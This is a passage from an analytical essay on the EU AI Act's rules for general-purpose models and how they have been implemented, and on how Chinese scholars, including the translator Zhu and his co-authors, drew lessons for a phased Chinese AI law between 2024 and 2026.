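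Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Until harmonised standards exist, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with the model rules. Zhu mostly calls this 行为守则, but in recital 81 he uses the same term for "codes of conduct", through which makers of lower-risk AI can voluntarily adopt stricter rules. Providers must comply with the model rules whether or not they follow the code of practice. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead of such binding duties, and a Chinese reader who knew of that dispute could conclude from Zhu's wording that the Act had adopted their position.

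Zhu may have corrected some of this wording in his later versions. Apart from the later co-written study, his only traceable comment on the tiers or the model rules is the forecast in his preface that a few clauses might still cause trouble before adoption. He does not criticize the rules there.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

Some rules took effect early, as the January text provided. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties of model providers since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

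Under recital 88, the code of practice should have been ready by early May 2025, three months before the model rules applied, but it appeared on 10 July. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers and one on safety and security for those with systemic-risk models. Later that month the Commission issued guidelines with a more practical test than the billion parameters of recital 60b. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This compute threshold is close to the figure for the billion-parameter model above.

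For the first year, the Commission could not fine model providers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes or a withdrawal from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The high-risk requirements, by contrast, have been postponed. They were due in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products, but the standards and guidelines that companies needed were late. The Commission proposed delaying the requirements until these were ready, by up to 16 months for the Annex III uses. Fudan University reports that Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates because they did not want to leave the timing to the Commission. The amendment, which East China University of Political Science and Law dates to June 2026, postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027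 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for products. The seller of the ranking program therefore has another year before the high-risk duties apply.

The same amendment added a ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and is not in Zhu's Article 5.

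## Lessons for Chinese lawmakers, 2024 to 2026

Zhu's recommendations for Chinese law come mainly from *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, a study he wrote with Wang and three other co-authors. They last consulted their online sources on 25 November 2024, so the paper probably dates from the end of that year. No passage is marked as Zhu's own, so the claims belong to all five authors.

The authors start from China's existing, scattered collection of laws, ministerial rules and technical standards. They argue that small experiments in autonomous driving and finance grew into national rules, and conclude that China should work towards a general AI law in phases.

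### The rules China already has

Laws passed by the National People's Congress, the national legislature, rank highest in the Chinese system. State Council regulations rank below them, followed by the rules of ministries and local authorities, and then by guidance documents. When the five authors wrote, China had no law or State Council regulation specifically on AI, but several affected it. For example, criminal law can apply to fraud committed with AI, and a regulation on protecting minors online deals with addictive algorithms.

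The most specific rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which has issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media such as deepfakes, and generative AI. Providers of certain services must register their algorithms with it before launch. The breakdown in the authors' source adds up to 2,579 registrations by August 2024, including 446 algorithms for information services. The authors' figure of over 2,579 for synthetic-media and generative systems alone is therefore too high.

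They also compare the AI provisions in China's sectoral laws with Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Their examples are enacted or proposed provisions on finance, road traffic, the environment and academic degrees. The overlap is looser than they suggest. Annex III includes credit scoring and the management of road traffic, but it has no environmental category. In education, it protects students when institutions use AI to admit, grade or monitor them, whereas the Chinese provision protects academic degrees by addressing whether students who let AI write their dissertations have cheated.

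The comparison of technical standards is more convincing. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement of the Act. The authors consider Chinese standards similar. Some are mandatory, and following the others can create a presumption of compliance or provide useful evidence in court. This benefit is less certain than the EU's, which the Act itself guarantees. In October 2024 the authors counted 35 published Chinese standards on AI and 36 in preparation. They found the two systems more alike than different, since both draw on international standards and set strict requirements for training data. In their view, the main difference is that China's larger digital economy creates more industrial demand for standards.

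Their definition of AI, they write, closely mirrors Article 3(1) of the Act. Their definition covers automated systems that have some autonomy and influence a physical or virtual environment through predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act also requires that the system *infer* from its input how to produce its output, which helps to separate AI from ordinary software, and it lists content among the outputs. Their definition lacks both elements, so it could arguably include a thermostat and less clearly includes an image generator. Their wording is closer to the Model Law, a proposal for a Chinese AI law from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Article 71 of the Model Law omits the same two elements in DigiChina's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

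### From road tests to national rules

Autonomous driving is the paper's more detailed case. In July 2017 the State Council named it an important AI industry, when China had no rules for testing driverless cars on public roads. Beijing issued the first local rules that December. Shanghai followed in February 2018 with more detailed conditions for starting, suspending and cancelling tests, and its own provisions on traffic violations and accident liability. In April three ministries standardised road testing nationwide.

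In 2021 China adopted a national classification of driving automation, and the ministries extended their rules from testing to trial services carrying passengers and goods. Shenzhen passed the first local legislation devoted to automated vehicles in 2022, which gave driverless cars a clear legal basis on its roads. In November 2023 the national government opened a pilot programme for putting highly automated vehicles on the market. Guidelines from the transport ministry allowed safety officers to supervise fully autonomous vehicles remotely in designated zones.

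By August 2024 the authorities had issued 16,000 test permits and opened 32,000 kilometres of road for testing. In Wuhan, more than 400 driverless taxis had completed 1.58 million trips.

The authors call this approach "pilot-first, phased implementation". Cities try out rules suited to local conditions, and the national government learns from the results. Later events support this account better than early ones do. Beijing's rules came only four months before the national ones, which left little time to collect evidence, and the authors describe the local and national efforts of 2018 as parallel. Shenzhen's ordinance had been in force for over a year before the national pilot of 2023, so it is a more plausible example of local experience informing national policy.

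Most of the national documents are also provisional. The road-testing rules of 2018 and 2021, the rules on vehicle data and the transport guidelines are all labelled "trial implementation". The experiments produced national rules, but the paper mentions only a proposed amendment to the road traffic law. Ministries cannot override a national law, so the legislature would probably have to settle who is liable when a car has no driver.

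The paper's other case, finance, fits the pattern less well. Automated investment advisers appeared in China in 2014 under loose rules, and many failed after 2016. Regulators then closed nearly all those run by firms outside the traditional financial sector and restricted those run by banks. For automated trading, the securities regulator issued national rules on monitoring and reporting in 2024. The finance case shows the value of treating each product separately, but the paper describes no local trial that became a national rule. The case could even support legislating earlier, because investors bore the cost of the loose rules.

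### A law in phases

The five authors recommend that courts and government agencies first adapt existing law to AI through guidance. They also recommend giving regional governments powers to test new rules on a small scale. Meanwhile, they want the legislature to pass short, targeted laws for urgent problems and develop a comprehensive law gradually. For all three recommendations, they cite a July 2024 news report about an expert who favoured phased legislation, so they are endorsing an existing proposal.

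They want a general law eventually, but they would develop standards and test rules first. The EU's experience gives this order some support, since late standards held up its high-risk requirements. A country that follows this order is less likely to have that problem, but its rules will be inconsistent for longer. They concede that coherence between sectors remains a challenge.

### Two drafts of a Chinese AI law

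The five authors present two scholarly proposals as possible models for the eventual law. The Model Law first appeared in August 2023 and reached version 2.0 in April 2024. The rival Scholarly Draft came out in March 2024, and *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides an English version. The authors describe the Model Law as centralised and precautionary, and the Scholarly Draft as flexible and friendlier to innovation. The translated texts broadly support this, although the Model Law translation is of version 1.0 and the authors also discuss version 2.0.

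| | Model Law, version 1.0 | Scholarly Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A National AI Office, with other departments cooperating | Existing departments, under a coordination mechanism |
| Strictest class | Products and services on a "negative list" | "Critical AI" |
| Main procedure for that class | Permit before development or supply | Registration after officials classify it as critical |
| Liability for harm | Developers and providers must prove they were not at fault | Only providers of critical AI must prove this |
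| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of annual revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover |
| Free, open-source AI | No general exemption | Outside the law |

A negative list names the activities that need permission and leaves the rest open. Under the Model Law, a company would need a permit even to develop a listed product, and the person in charge would have to be a Chinese citizen. The review would normally take up to 45 days once the application was complete. For unlisted products, the company would only need to file with the authorities within ten working days of launch. The Model Law is stricter than the AI Act for listed products, since the Act lets many providers assess their own high-risk systems.

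Version 1.0 also has a chapter on promoting AI through public computing power, shared data and state purchasing, and it provides for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing products. The authors credit version 2.0 with turning towards incentives, such as tax benefits for investment in safety. They are right about the tax benefits, but version 1.0 already supported industry.

"Critical AI" in the Scholarly Draft includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. The last category resembles the AI Act's systemic-risk class, but the draft gives no figures for these levels. Separate provisions cover particular uses, including medicine, news, the courts and driverless cars.

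Wang and colleagues overstate how light this draft is. They write that compliance duties begin only after a system is designated as critical, but in the translation every developer and provider must assess security risks before offering a product (Article 42) and report major incidents (Article 43). The draft also keeps licensing for driverless cars, which would need approval for testing and for sale. Its maximum percentage fine is higher than the Model Law's.

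The draft is more generous to developers than the AI Act in other respects. Developers could train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use had a different purpose from the original and did not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The Act instead requires model providers to respect rights holders' opt-outs. The Act's exemptions for open-source models are also narrower than the draft's.

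The five authors overstate how similarly the two proposals define AI. They suggest that both reflect a definition that the EU adopted, with small changes, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. But the Scholarly Draft defines AI differently, as technology that uses computers to simulate intelligent human behaviour.

### Other Chinese readings of the Act

Phased legislation was not the usual recommendation in 2024. In the forum *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, 2024), contributors to both proposals discussed why an AI law was necessary and feasible. The journal's editors wrote in their introduction that most scholars now wanted to speed up legislation, though they disagreed about its aims and rules.

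In *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), two scholars in Chongqing, propose a middle course that combines a general law containing the rules common to all AI with specific rules for fields such as medicine, finance and transport. A national regulator would coordinate the work, and sectoral authorities would write the details. They argue that specific rules suit China because, as a single state, it can respond faster to each new use. The EU, in their view, needed one law to stop its member states from dividing the market, and negotiating a separate law for every sector would have taken too much effort.

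Xu and Zhang agree with the five authors about sectoral rules but want the general law sooner. They fear existing regulators will compete for attractive powers and pass difficult cases to one another. This is a serious objection to the phased strategy, and local experiments alone would not resolve it.

They also want risk categories to change with use and experience. Driverless cars, for example, might start as high-risk and move to low-risk as the technology and roads improve. They argue that the Act fixes its categories too rigidly and that its ban on manipulation could catch ordinary shopping recommendations. The criticism of the ban goes too far, because the ban requires actual or likely significant harm. They also say the Act's reach beyond Europe harms international cooperation, but they recommend that Chinese law cover foreign activities that may affect Chinese interests.

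According to Xu and Zhang, Ding Xiaodong, whose translation of the Act competes with Zhu's, favours passing laws for particular sectors and uses first and a unified law later. Ding and Zhu therefore came to similar conclusions about the order of legislation, one alone and the other with co-authors. Su and Shen prefer to combine general and special laws. In *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动* (2025), written with Chen Xu'anli, Shen later stressed the advantage of quick, use-specific domestic rules.

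*欧盟《人工智能法》的实施压力与规则外溢* (2026) argues that the Act is too complex and too dependent on good enforcement to serve as a complete model. It recommends that China borrow selectively from the Act, including its risk-based rules, sandboxes and phased implementation, which allows a comprehensive law to take effect in stages.

### Zhu's view in 2025

In October 2025 Zhu returned to Chinese regulation as first author of a paper in *Science*, *China's emerging regulation toward an open future for AI*. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), describes a system of six pillars, including exemptions from filing for open-source releases and academic research, specialised internet courts, and the gradual introduction of products from closed tests to real use, with driverless cars again the example. Zhu and the coauthors concluded that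 the system had encouraged open-source innovation and kept safety risks under control.

The subtitle of the *Science* paper presents legislative proposals as a way to make the rules clearer, simpler and more consistent. Scattered rules tend to lack these qualities, so the paper is compatible with the earlier call for an eventual general law.

Xinhua also reports Zhu's own view that China's framework and its principles could offer a "ready-made blueprint" for governing AI globally. This is more ambitious than anything in the five-author paper, and it is in some tension with that paper's argument for adapting rules to local conditions. A country without China's large technology firms, or its ability to run city-level trials, might find the blueprint hard to use.

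### What happened to the national law

The State Council's 2024 plan again included the draft AI law from its 2023 plan. Wang and colleagues took the vague, preparatory official language as a sign that the government would proceed cautiously. They were proved right when the 2025 plan dropped the draft law and referred more loosely to legislation for the healthy development of AI.

That April, Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, said a comprehensive law was not immediately urgent. MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025) adds that he was reluctant to draw on the EU's risk-based approach. Narrower measures went ahead, with rules on labelling AI-generated content taking effect in September 2025 and an amended Cybersecurity Law with a provision on AI following in January 2026.

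Some scholarly opinion moved in the same direction. Zhang Linghan had helped write the Scholarly Draft and, by Xu and Zhang's account, supported a unified law in 2024. In April 2026 she wrote in *China Daily* that effective governance may depend "less on a unified grand design" than on responding to new risks and refining the rules. She still regarded small, targeted measures as a transition to a more comprehensive framework. A month later Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommended "moving fast in small steps".

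The State Council returned to comprehensive legislation in 2026. By June, according to the essay *中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配* (2026), China had committed to more research on AI legislation and would move on to drafting. The essay warns against building the law around a list of risks, because such a list can ignore differences in AI systems' capabilities. In September the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI, the kind of instrument the five authors had wanted early in the process.

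This sequence is close to what they recommended, but there is no sign that their paper influenced it. Officials had their own reasons for caution, and the paper partly described existing practice. The government does not appear to have published a draft of the general law by early December 2026. Zhu has made no traceable comment on the plans of 2025 and 2026 or on the court's guidance.
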